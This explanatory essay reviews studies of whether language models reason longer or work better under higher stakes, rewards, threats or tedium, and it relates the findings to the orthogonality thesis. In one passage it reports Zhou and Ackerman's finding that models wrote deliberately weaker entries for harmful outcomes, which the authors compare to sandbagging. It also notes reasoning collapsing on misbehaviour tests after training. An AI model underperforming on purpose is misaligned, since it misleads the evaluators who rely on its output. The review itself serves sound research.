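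The rule depends on regular feedback, which most reasoning problems don't provide. A model may write thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem before it knows whether its approach will work. People also find some divisions of time harder than others. In *The influence of rewards on (sub-)optimal interleaving* (Janssen, Everaert and colleagues, 2019), participants divided their effort between two copies of a simple game that awarded points in different ways. They divided it well when one game awarded points at a steady rate and the other awarded fewer with each step. They had more trouble when one game's rewards shrank while the other's started small and grew. Reasoning problems resemble the second case when accuracy rises only after a minimum length of reasoning, because early effort brings little visible gain.

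When time is very short, people tend to favour easy items, according to research cited in *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*. That matches the best split of 1,200 tokens in the two-problem example. Fan and colleagues' models also shifted away from harder questions when tokens were scarcer, but they still gave them slightly more tokens than easy ones, even when the budget couldn't cover every question. The correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 on five-question exams to 0.11 on 20-question exams. None of these studies gave people and models the same problems, so they can't show which divides a budget better.

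## Whether stakes, rewards and framing change a model's effort

In Fan and colleagues' exams, models hardly favoured the questions worth more points. This might mean that higher stakes don't make them reason longer, or it might reflect those models' poor planning of a shared budget. A cleaner test would give a model one task and vary only the stakes.

### Three reasons a trace might get longer

If a model reasons for longer after a researcher adds a sentence about a reward to the prompt, it may have treated the sentence as an instruction to try harder. The sentence may also have made the problem harder by adding something else to consider. Or the model may prefer the outcome on offer and work harder to bring it about. Only this last explanation would match the behavior of Frömer's participants, who answered faster for a dollar than for ten cents.

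The earlier worked example shows how easily a researcher could confuse these causes. With a prize of 1, a penalty of 0.0001 per token and a difficulty of $k = 1{,}000$, the best length is about 2,300 tokens. Doubling the prize raises it to about 3,000. An instruction that makes the solver act as if the penalty were halved has the same effect, and so does raising $k$ to about 1,700.

Accuracy can reveal a change in difficulty, because the solver's chance of success falls from 90% to 83% if the problem gets harder but rises to 95% if the prize doubles or the penalty halves. Neither reasoning length nor accuracy can show whether a model is following an instruction or acting on a preference. To test that, the experimenter has to keep the instructions the same and change only the outcome.

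### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran an experiment of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, thousands of times over. Some outcomes were lives saved, of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species, and others were political policies. The researchers then fitted a utility $u$ to each outcome, so that

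$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the noise in the comparison. The larger the gap in utility, the more reliably the model chooses the outcome with the higher one. The resulting ranking is the model's elicited preference.

The rankings were highly consistent. On average, they predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers held back from the fitting. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. Among policies, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal highest and a nationwide ban on abortion lowest.

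Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes. There were 8,400 comparisons in all.

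Zhou and Ackerman tested three other changes to the prompt. They compared prompts with and without an exhortation about the importance of the competition and the need to do well, keeping the promised outcome the same. They compared telling the model that it was "world-class" at the task against telling it that it was "skilled". They also compared a prompt that described a harmful outcome against one that mentioned no sponsor or outcome. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written with the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

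| Versions compared | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred one | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Exhortation or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

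The preferred outcomes did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A larger gap in utility didn't reliably help either, but exhortation reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28.

Exhorting the models produced entries that easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, so the models could have written better for the outcomes they preferred. But entries written for those outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with entries from the ordinary prompt.

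Exhortation also lengthened the writing, a change that can be measured without the judges. It added an average of 17 words to essays and 66 to incident reports. The judges tended to favour longer entries, so length may explain some of the improvement, but essays written with exhortation also had deeper arguments after the analysis adjusted for length. Essays written for preferred and less preferred outcomes differed in length by an average of 0.3 words.

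### Why the other prompts worked

The exhortation's success is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions. A model with no preferences about the competition could respond in the same way. The exhortation combined an instruction with a claim about importance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the outcome at stake was the same with and without the exhortation, so a preference for that outcome can't explain the improvement.

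Calling the model "world-class" may simply change which kind of writer it imitates. Language models first learn to continue text, and the text that follows a description of an excellent essayist is likely to be better than the text that follows a description of a competent one. The prompt contains no instruction to work harder and no offer of a reward.

When its work would lead to a harmful outcome, the model wrote worse entries, even though the writing task was the same and nothing told it to do less. This is the study's best evidence that a model's performance can depend on the consequences of its work. The essays were also about 15 words shorter, and the incident reports about 25. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. They removed outright refusals before the analysis, so refusals can't explain the result.

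This effect may still come from refusal training rather than a general preference. The researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it write a shorter, weaker response when it doesn't refuse. If disliking an outcome were enough to weaken an entry, entries should also get worse as a policy falls in the model's ranking, but the researchers found no reliable trend for policies or any other type of outcome. The comparison is also less controlled than the one between preferred and less preferred outcomes, because only the harmful version mentioned a sponsor. Comparing harmful and harmless outcomes under the same sponsor would remove this difference.

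### How far the null result reaches

Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of the writing, not the length of any reasoning. They didn't use the models' reasoning modes in the main experiment. When they repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on, they again found no benefit from preferred outcomes, but they still measured only quality. A model could have reasoned for longer without writing a better essay.

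Such an effect should be easier to detect on problems with checkable answers, where longer reasoning often helps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with no outcome at stake. The researchers found no reliable benefit on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, either. These results make a large effect on problem-solving unlikely, but showing whether the models tried harder without success would require token counts.

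The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Its confidence interval rules out a benefit as large as the "world-class" prompt's, but not a win rate of 53%. The effects of reward on Frömer's participants were small too. More than half of the comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes ended in ties, so a finer measure of quality might reveal a difference.

Another possible explanation is that the models didn't expect anyone to fund the outcomes. Psychologists usually pay their participants, whereas a model only reads that something will happen. This weakness is common in experiments on language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies that ran economic experiments on them. Four described a hypothetical incentive in the prompt, two did so for only some tasks, and six described none.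 But the harmful outcomes were just as hypothetical, and they did change the writing. Disbelief therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the models react to harmful content whether or not they believe it.

Preferences elicited in one setting may not carry over well to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers in a series of choices, then used them to predict how the same models would play games. The comparison used only the last round of each game, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions were often wrong, most consistently about how much money the model would earn for itself. If elicited preferences don't predict a model's choices in a game well, they may also be a poor guide to what it would work for.

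### Rewards, threats and futility

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced on more than 1,300 small tasks. They put one of ten motivating or demotivating messages before each task. One message promised a $1,000 reward for success, and others threatened a loss of money, appealed to guilt or called the task meaningless. None of the five is a reasoning model, so the token counts measure the length of the answer rather than of a separate reasoning trace.

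The models rated themselves as more motivated after every encouraging message, but their behaviour was less consistent. Threatening a loss reliably lengthened their answers, while the effect of promising a reward varied from model to model. Messages calling the task futile or meaningless shortened the answers and lowered their quality. Without any message, the correlation between a model's self-rated motivation and the length of its answer was only 0.18.

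The futility result is the least informative about preferences. The message said that the task was probably too difficult, that the model's effort would make no difference and that there was "no point in trying hard". The answer could have been shorter because of the claim about difficulty, because trying had less value, or because the message was close to an instruction to do less.

The threatened loss is better evidence that stakes can affect output length. Nahum and colleagues compare its effect to loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about losing a sum than about gaining the same sum. But a threat is also a sign that the user wants a thorough answer, and models are trained on a great deal of human writing in which people take more care when threatened. A useful control would be to threaten a loss that doesn't depend on how well the model does. If the answers still got longer,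 the threatening tone would be the likely cause.

### When high stakes make a decision easier

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, varied the stakes and counted reasoning tokens. They asked 21 models to act as a manager and assign special projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, the prompt stated the difference in expected accuracy between the worker and the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. Some prompts also said that the project was of low, medium or high importance to the organisation. Each model answered each prompt 40 times.

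All ten models with available token counts reasoned longer when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers, at both low and high stakes. Their reasoning length tracked the difficulty of the choice, which was harder when the model had to weigh accuracy against enjoyment.

More surprisingly, nine of the ten models reasoned less when a project was labelled high-stakes than when the same project was labelled low-stakes. Only Gemini 4 reasoned more. If more important decisions deserve more thought, most of the models seem to have adjusted their effort in the wrong direction. Using the same projects with different labels avoids many of the problems of comparing traces from different questions.

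However, the label also changed how difficult the decision was. Collins and colleagues measured how each decision-maker traded accuracy against enjoyment by fitting

$$P(\text{assign to the human}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{acc}}\,\Delta x + \beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho)$$

where $\Delta x$ is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, $\rho$ is the human's enjoyment and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The ratio $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$ is an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to make up for one point of accuracy. Among 600 human participants, it rose from about 3 at low stakes to 6 at high stakes. Most models changed much more, and at high stakes 11 of the 21 had an exchange rate above 20.

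Suppose the human would be 10 points less accurate than the AI but would enjoy the project 40 points more than their usual work. At an exchange rate of 3, 30 points of enjoyment make up for the lower accuracy, so the choice is fairly close. At a rate of 20, it would take 200 points, but the enjoyment scale stops at 100, so the choice can be made on accuracy alone. At high stakes, five models never chose the less accurate worker, however much the person would have enjoyed the project.

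Reasoning less at high stakes could therefore be sensible, since more thought can't change such a decision, however important it is. The results don't prove that the models reasoned less for this reason, but they do mean we can't treat the shorter traces as evidence that the models were indifferent to the stakes.

To separate stakes from difficulty, the researchers could compare decisions that are equally close at low and high stakes. They could find projects on which a model divides its 40 answers about evenly at low stakes, and different projects on which it does so at high stakes. This wouldn't work for a model that always follows accuracy at high stakes, because it has no close decisions there. It would be simpler to use problems with a single correct answer. A hard sum takes the same steps to solve whether a hospital or a quiz depends on the answer, so the researchers could change the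 stakes without changing the difficulty.

The experiment can't show whether people would also have thought less at high stakes. Participants had to wait at least five seconds before answering each question, which may have hidden differences in how long they wanted to think.

### Stakes and caution in risky choices

High stakes can also change which answer a model prefers. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gambles. For example, a model might choose between an even chance of 20 points or nothing and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 points. The researchers found the guaranteed amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. A lower amount means more caution.

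They then told the models that the points had consequences. If the model was playing for itself or another AI, more points would mean more computer processors for the recipient, or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpfulness. If it was playing for a person, each point was worth $10. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choices in response to at least one of these consequences. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes across the nine models, 18 were towards caution.

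Larger sums also made some models more cautious. When the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value Claude Opus 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 5% to about 15%. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious, while the smaller models Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick barely changed.

Many models therefore take account of stakes described in a prompt, even hypothetical ones. This makes it less likely that Zhou and Ackerman's models failed to write better simply because models ignore such descriptions, although the two studies tested different models. But Mikaelson and colleagues measured choices, not reasoning length, and a description can change what a model chooses without changing how hard it works. For example, a model that compares the average value of the gamble with the sure payment does the same calculation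 whether the numbers stand for points or dollars.

### A default option that made reasoning more expensive

How a choice is presented can also affect how much a model reasons. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), models chose between baskets of prizes whose values were hidden. Before choosing, a model could reveal the values one at a time, usually for 2 points each. On some trials, the game started by offering a default basket, which the model could accept or decline.

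Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when there was a default. Cherep and colleagues suggest that it may have needed extra reasoning to evaluate the offer. The figure is an estimate of money spent, not reasoning tokens, so some of the increase may have come from other text.

Even if the increase was all reasoning, it doesn't suggest that the model cared more about the result, because the default changed the problem itself. It gave the model another decision and some useful information, since the game chose the default by a simple rule that tended to pick good baskets. People earned an average of 161 points without a default and 175 with one.

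The experiment also showed that reasoning affects how strongly a default influences the model. At its minimal effort setting, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, compared with 88% for people. At medium effort, it accepted the default less often than people did, but running it cost more than 100 times as much. A researcher who finds that a prompt's framing changes a model's choices should therefore check whether the effect persists at a higher effort setting, since it may disappear once the model has reasoned about how much weight the framing deserves.

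### Shorter reasoning in one kind of test

Training may also make a model reason less in one context than in another. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that further training could make a model's reasoning collapse on tests of whether it would misbehave, while leaving its performance on tests of ability largely unaffected. The collapse was a side effect of training, and an extra training step prevented it, but someone who saw only the finished model might think it was unwilling to reason about its own conduct.

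This is a problem for any experiment that compares reasoning length between two goals. Prompts about different goals use different words and describe different situations, and a model may have learned to respond to them differently in training. It could reason briefly about one goal because similar prompts in its training had short answers, without valuing that goal any less. Researchers could check for this by rewording the prompts or by changing only the outcome, as Zhou and Ackerman did.

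### Reasoning towards a welcome conclusion

A model's preference for one answer over another might also affect how long it reasons. People often look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and a model might similarly check a result more often when it conflicts with its preference. The total length of its reasoning might not change much, because it could use fewer tokens on results that fit the preference.

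The nearest evidence is about beliefs. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to each answer before reasoning. These beliefs skewed the reasoning that followed and affected how the models used it to reach an answer. But expecting an answer to be true is different from preferring it, so this result doesn't show that preferences have the same effect.

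To test whether a model's preferences affect how long it reasons, researchers could show it the same table of figures with different labels. One version would show that a policy the model ranks highly had failed, and the other would show the same for a policy it ranks low. The arithmetic would be identical, so it couldn't explain any difference in reasoning length. The researchers would also need to measure the model's prior beliefs about each policy, because a surprising result may take longer to check whether or not it fits the model's preferences.

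## Whether models avoid tedious tasks

Psychologists infer the human cost of mental effort mainly from choices, such as the card players' preference for the easy deck. Most of the experiments on stakes gave a model a task and measured how much it wrote or how well it did. A model might work equally thoroughly on every task it is given but still choose the easier one when offered two.

### A short list or a long one

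In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models prompts that each contained two versions of one task, one with twice as many items as the other. The model had to write "A" or "B" on the first line and then complete the version it had picked. Economists call a preference "revealed" when it comes from a choice with consequences, and here the consequence was having to do the chosen version.

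Three of the six tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms. The prompts didn't call any task tedious or creative. For most tasks the shorter version had between 5 and 80 items. Each model made 900 choices.

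A model might take the shorter version simply because it is shorter, so the researchers compared the two kinds of task at equal output length. For each model and task, they fitted

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b \log_2 T)$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the shorter version took, including any reasoning, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. They then averaged this probability over a range of lengths. The tedium gap is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones. If a model took the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious work and 50% of the time for creative work, its gap would be 0.3.

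Models usually chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The gap's correlation with an index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning, though the second result could be chance (p = 0.10). Both figures are rough because each is based on only nine models. With six other measures of capability, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. Among the reasoning models, the gap was larger in the more capable ones because they chose both shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones.

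Wang and colleagues argue that saving tokens can't explain this, because models that were only minimizing output length would also choose the shorter creative lists. They also point out that developers train models to be helpful assistants, and many users want help with this kind of work.

### Other reasons to pick the shorter list

Unlike the creative tasks, such as writing metaphors, the tedious tasks had right answers, so a model might have picked the shorter list to avoid mistakes. If it converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right and a 20% chance with 160. The trend with capability counts against the simplest form of this explanation, since for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the chances are much closer, at 92% and 85%. But stronger models may also be better at anticipating their mistakes. The researchers released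 the models' responses, so someone could check whether accuracy fell on the longer lists and whether the models that lost the most accuracy avoided those lists most.

The comparison with creative tasks controls for a general habit of brevity, but training could have taught models different habits for different tasks. GRPO's division by length favours shorter answers among the correct ones to checkable problems. Judges of writing often favour longer pieces, as they did in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A model trained in both ways might prefer short lists of conversions and long lists of jokes even if it had no aversion to tedium.

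Tasks of equal length can also contain different numbers of items. A converted temperature takes only a few tokens, while a crossword clue is a whole phrase, so 400 tokens from a model that doesn't reason first might cover 100 temperatures but only 40 clues. A model that avoids tasks with many items would then show a tedium gap.

The order of the options is a smaller problem. Wang and colleagues randomised which version came first, so a habit of picking the first option could hide a gap but not create one. A model that always picks the first option takes the shorter version half the time, whatever the task. In another of the study's experiments, where the same models chose between professional assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. The fitted curves for the tedium test don't adjust for position, so the gap may grow with capability partly because weaker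 models choose by position.

### Stated motivation and choice

Nahum and colleagues found that motivating and demotivating messages changed the length of five models' answers. They also asked the same models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when they asked twice (an average correlation of 0.88). Programming tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ones.

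In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks drawn at random. On average, the task they chose was rated about 12 points higher than the other. It had the higher rating in only 57.6% of pairs, though tied ratings may lower that figure.

A message attached to one of the two tasks had a larger effect. The models chose that task 81.1% of the time when the message promised $1,000, 62.1% when it threatened a punishment, and 12.5% when it described the task as futile. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which one carried the message. All five models favoured the task with the promised reward, but the same promise had no consistent effect on the length of their answers, and preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing in Zhou and Ackerman's study. The prompt told the models to carry out the task they chose, but the researchers stopped them once they had chosen. Choosing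 a task takes almost no work, so choosing the one with a reward is weak evidence that a model would work harder for it.

To measure work separately, each task was given alone, and GPT-4o scored the answer on seven qualities, one of which was effort and engagement. A model's motivation rating before the task correlated at 0.31 with its effort score and 0.33 with its overall score. Messages calling the task futile or meaningless lowered the effort score in every model. Encouraging messages raised it only in some models, and in those they raised effort more than overall performance.

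However, GPT-4o's effort scores correlated so strongly with its scores for completion (0.83) and quality (0.81) that they may mostly reflect how good an answer looked. The mix of tasks could also produce the link between motivation and performance. Some tasks required physical or illegal actions, and the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which made counting to a billion impossible regardless of motivation. Motivation ratings also correlated with the models' ratings of their own mastery (0.78), so a model may give low ratings to tasks it expects to fail. This alternative explanation also applies to long lists of conversions.

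### Imitating people who dislike dull work

Human writing is full of complaints about boring jobs, and a model trained on it could reproduce the attitude. Nahum and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some people judged how motivated a typical person would be to do each task, and others judged how motivated an AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated with both, at 0.47 for the typical person and 0.39 for the AI system, even though the two sets of human ratings were not reliably related to each other. The models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, as people expected of a person but not of an AI. Because a model can't do that work, imitation seems the most likely source of the rating.

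In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) raises a similar objection to research on whether models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. Williams argues that existing tests don't adequately separate a felt state from a preference, a judgement of value, or role-play. In one study that Williams examines, Ren and colleagues inserted pairs of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked which "experience" had made it happier. Some of the conversations involved mundane clerical work.

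If a model had learned an aversion to tedium by imitating people, it would still avoid tedious tasks. But it would avoid what people find dull, which may have little to do with how much computation a task requires. Comparing each model with its base version, from before it was trained to be an assistant, would help show whether the aversion came from human text, but Wang and colleagues had no access to base versions.

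*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows that text about people can change which tasks a model picks. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads that made different claims about what AI users mostly want. They then reused Wang and colleagues' forced choice with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, varying who would benefit: the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody.

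The researchers estimated a utility for each beneficiary from each model's choices. Before the extra training, the utility of helping the user was 1.57 higher than helping a third party, 2.82 higher than benefiting the model itself, and 2.94 higher than doing work nobody would read. On the usual logistic scale, a difference of 1.57 means the model picks the user's task about 83% of the time when the tasks are otherwise equal, and 2.94 means about 95%. In copies trained on documents describing users as exploitative, the difference between the user and a third party fell to 0.15, which means picking the user's task about 54% of the time. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo.

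Each task appeared with several beneficiaries, so differences in length or difficulty between tasks can't easily explain these results. Training to be helpful probably explains why the user ranked first among the beneficiaries. The analysis adjusts for tedium but doesn't test whether a good purpose makes tedious work more acceptable, as it can for people.

The studies controlled for different things:

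| Possible problem | Wang and colleagues | Nahum and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | Random order | Random order | Both orders, with an adjustment for position |
| Choice without consequences | Model did the chosen task | Model expected to do the task but stopped after choosing | Model told to do the task; choice read from its first token |
| Output length | Equal lengths compared | No control | Same tasks for each beneficiary |
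| Expected accuracy | No control | No control | Same tasks for each beneficiary |
| Imitation of people | No base versions | Comparison with human ratings | Copies trained on different texts |

### A demand-selection test for models

A tedious task, such as sorting 80 words, can take little effort, and a hard one, such as solving a good crossword clue, can be interesting. Kool's two decks required the same dull judgements but different amounts of mental control. If tokens measure a model's effort, Wang and colleagues compared tasks that took equal effort, so the tedium gap shows a preference for one kind of work over another.

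An equivalent of the card experiment would let models choose between two versions of the same kind of work that required different amounts of reasoning but had equal accuracy and answer length. Nobody appears to have published such a test on language models. In the closest experiment, by Sun and colleagues, models read a task and chose an effort level for it. But the researchers told the models to choose the lowest level that would work, and accuracy differed between levels, so choosing a low level wouldn't show a dislike of effort. The models' choices also weren't consistently better than random assignment, which suggests that models can't reliably judge from a task's description how much reasoning it needs.

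A better test could use the cup problem. Each prompt would list 20 swaps and ask where one cup ended up. The light version would also give the arrangement after the fifteenth swap, leaving five to follow, while the heavy version would give it after the fifth, leaving fifteen. The prompts would be equally long, and each answer would be one word. Researchers would first have to check that each model was equally accurate on both versions and reasoned for longer on the heavy one, since some models might ignore the given arrangement and follow all 20 swaps.

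The two versions would have neutral names, such as blue and green, and the researchers would swap the names and the order of the options between sessions. The model would work through several problems of each colour, then repeatedly choose a colour and solve a problem of that colour. Kool's participants could learn from experience which deck was harder, but a model could learn this only from the text in its context, so its earlier reasoning would have to stay there.

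A preference for the light version could still come from training that penalises tokens. Sun and colleagues note that Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget, and that the training of Inkling, another open-weight model, penalised every token. These penalties reward a model for solving a problem in fewer tokens, not for picking an easier problem. Researchers could train two copies of one model, with and without a penalty, and give both the test. If only the penalised copy preferred the light version, the penalty would have affected what the model chooses to do as well as how it reasons.

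Researchers could also measure how strong the preference is by offering extra points for the heavy version until the model chose both versions equally often, as Westbrook and colleagues did with money. They could then repeat the test with more swaps left to follow. If the points needed rose in proportion to the extra reasoning, the model would be choosing as though each token lost it a fixed number of points. If one extra point were always enough, the preference would matter little except when both versions offered the same number of points.

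## What this implies for separating goals from competence

Models dislike tedious lists and write less well for harmful causes. Whether this is a problem for separating goals from competence depends on what "separating" means. Some writers claim only that goals and intelligence could vary independently in some possible system. Others expect ordinary training to produce a system whose goal a designer could replace without changing its skills.

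### A search process that accepts any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that intelligence and final goals are "axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be excellent at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on one beach as its only final goal.

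Bostrom allows exceptions for very simple systems, which may lack the memory for complicated goals, and for agents that urgently want to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist.

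Experiments on today's models can't refute a claim about what is possible. Even if every current model's skills depended on its goals, someone might build a different kind of system. The experiments bear on a stronger claim, which johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, makes about trained systems. The argument has four steps:

1. Training on varied problems favours general methods, partly because one general method takes up less of a network than many special ones.
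2. Hard problems break into smaller ones. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle includes planning one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A system can use the same search process for both only if that process accepts different goals.
3. The shortcuts that make a search fast depend mainly on the surroundings, not on the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, is a useful guide to driving between most pairs of cities.
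4. A capable system will therefore probably contain a search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and a new goal will redirect it.

The main example is people, who can take on almost any job. For instance, johnswentworth describes someone who had to build a prototype office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas.

The same writer's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* turns this into a safety proposal. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained network, find its representation of a suitable goal, such as what the user intends, and direct the search toward that goal. They would still have to choose the right goal, and the plan fails if the network has no search process.

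In the comments on that proposal, one critic disputes the third step using the example of Stockfish, the chess program. Much of its strength comes from shortcuts that help only with winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but its estimates of which moves win would no longer guide it and its tables of solved endgames would be useless, so it would be much worse at the new goal than at winning. The author replies that there are general ways to invent shortcuts, such as ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version first.

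Neither side can settle this by inspecting today's networks. *Searching for Search* points out that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn and no clear definition of search.

### The argument from human effort

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts, starts from how people come to have values. It proposes that rewards build up many small influences on behaviour, called shards, each active in particular situations. A child who gets juice after reaching for it comes to want juice and also learns how to get it, in much the same situations. The theory concerns what learning tends to produce, so it can be true even if Bostrom is right about what is possible.

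Mental effort suggests one way in which values and skills could grow together. The argument runs:

1. People think harder about what they value.
2. Thinking harder improves their performance, and practice builds lasting skill.
3. People's competence at pursuing a goal therefore depends partly on how much they value it.
4. Reasoning models distribute effort in a similar way.
5. A model will therefore be less competent at pursuing a goal that it doesn't value.

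The first premise has good support, although the effects that Frömer and colleagues measured were only a few milliseconds. The second is often true, but some people who deliberate more when offered money do no better. It also combines two effects that are easier to separate in a model than in a person. Someone who neglects algebra for years gets worse at it, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so giving careless answers doesn't make it less skilled.

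The conclusion also depends on what it means to give a model a goal. A user who writes a new instruction doesn't change the model's values, so if those values control its effort, it may do the new task without full effort. A designer who replaced the values would redirect the effort too. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for redirecting a model by instruction than for the proposal to retarget its search.

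Experiments on reasoning length bear most directly on the fourth premise.

### Three accounts of reasoning length

A *general allocator* takes the current goal as an input, estimates the benefit of further reasoning for that goal, and stops when the benefit no longer justifies the tokens. Russell's Othello program works roughly like this. If a model contained such a process, a designer could change the goal and the model would still allocate its reasoning sensibly.

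A model with *trained habits* has learned how much to write for each kind of problem, and features of the prompt trigger the habit. Zhai and colleagues' classifier, which has no information about what an answer is worth, is a simple example.

With *value-gated effort*, the model works harder when it prefers the outcome its work would produce. This is the closest of the three to the argument from human effort. It has a weaker form, in which value affects only how long the model reasons, and a stronger form, in which value also affects how well it uses each token.

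| Test | General allocator | Trained habits | Value-gated effort | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes, same problem | Longer reasoning if more thought could help | No change unless the wording triggers a habit | More effort for preferred outcomes | Preferred outcomes did not improve writing; harmful ones made it worse |
| Instructions about effort | Adjusts to any clear instruction | Responds to instructions like those in training | Works less on instructions that serve unwelcome outcomes | DeepSeek-R1 ignored token budgets; L1, trained on them, followed them; exhortation improved writing |
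| Shared budget | Tokens go where they add most | Usual length for each problem, in the order given | Tokens go to problems whose outcomes it prefers | Models mostly followed the printed order and hardly favoured questions worth more points |
| Accuracy at equal length under different goals | Same | Same if the problem and wording match | Same in the weaker form; lower for less valued goals in the stronger form | No direct test |

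The shared-budget results are the strongest evidence against a general allocator. Some of the failures could come from bad forecasts, since a model could have the goal of allocating its tokens well and still mispredict how many a problem will need. But the models also barely responded to whether a question was worth 15 points or 1, and recognizing that difference requires no forecast.

Wang and colleagues also report in *R³-Bench* how often models changed their strategy after learning something new during a contest with tools. Four of the six models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of contests, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. A good initial plan may not need changing, so a low rate isn't in itself a failure. But GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 both fell far short of the hindsight division in some subjects, which suggests that they had reason to change their strategy.

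The direct test counts against value-gated effort, because models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman point out that even with 1,000 human lives at stake, models did no better than when the prompt had nothing at stake. Models did write worse for harmful causes, which fits value-gated effort but could also be a habit left over from refusal training.

The trained-habit account fits the findings best, partly because almost any result could come from a habit if nobody has to say in advance what triggers it. The best evidence for it comes from models whose training is known. L1, which was rewarded in training for keeping to stated lengths, keeps to them, while models trained on one problem at a time are bad at dividing a budget among several problems.

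The reasoning itself may still be able to serve different goals. A satellite navigator that always searched for exactly two seconds would still accept any destination. On a long journey it might stop before finding a good route, whatever the driver's reason for going. Similarly, a reasoning model could plan for many different goals and still have a rigid habit about when to stop.

The separation between goals and competence isn't complete, because an efficient search has to decide which parts of a problem deserve attention. johnswentworth counts this decision as part of search. If a model divides its reasoning budget poorly among several problems, that is some evidence against an efficient general search that covers them all at once. It is weak evidence about search within a single problem, where the same models often do very well.

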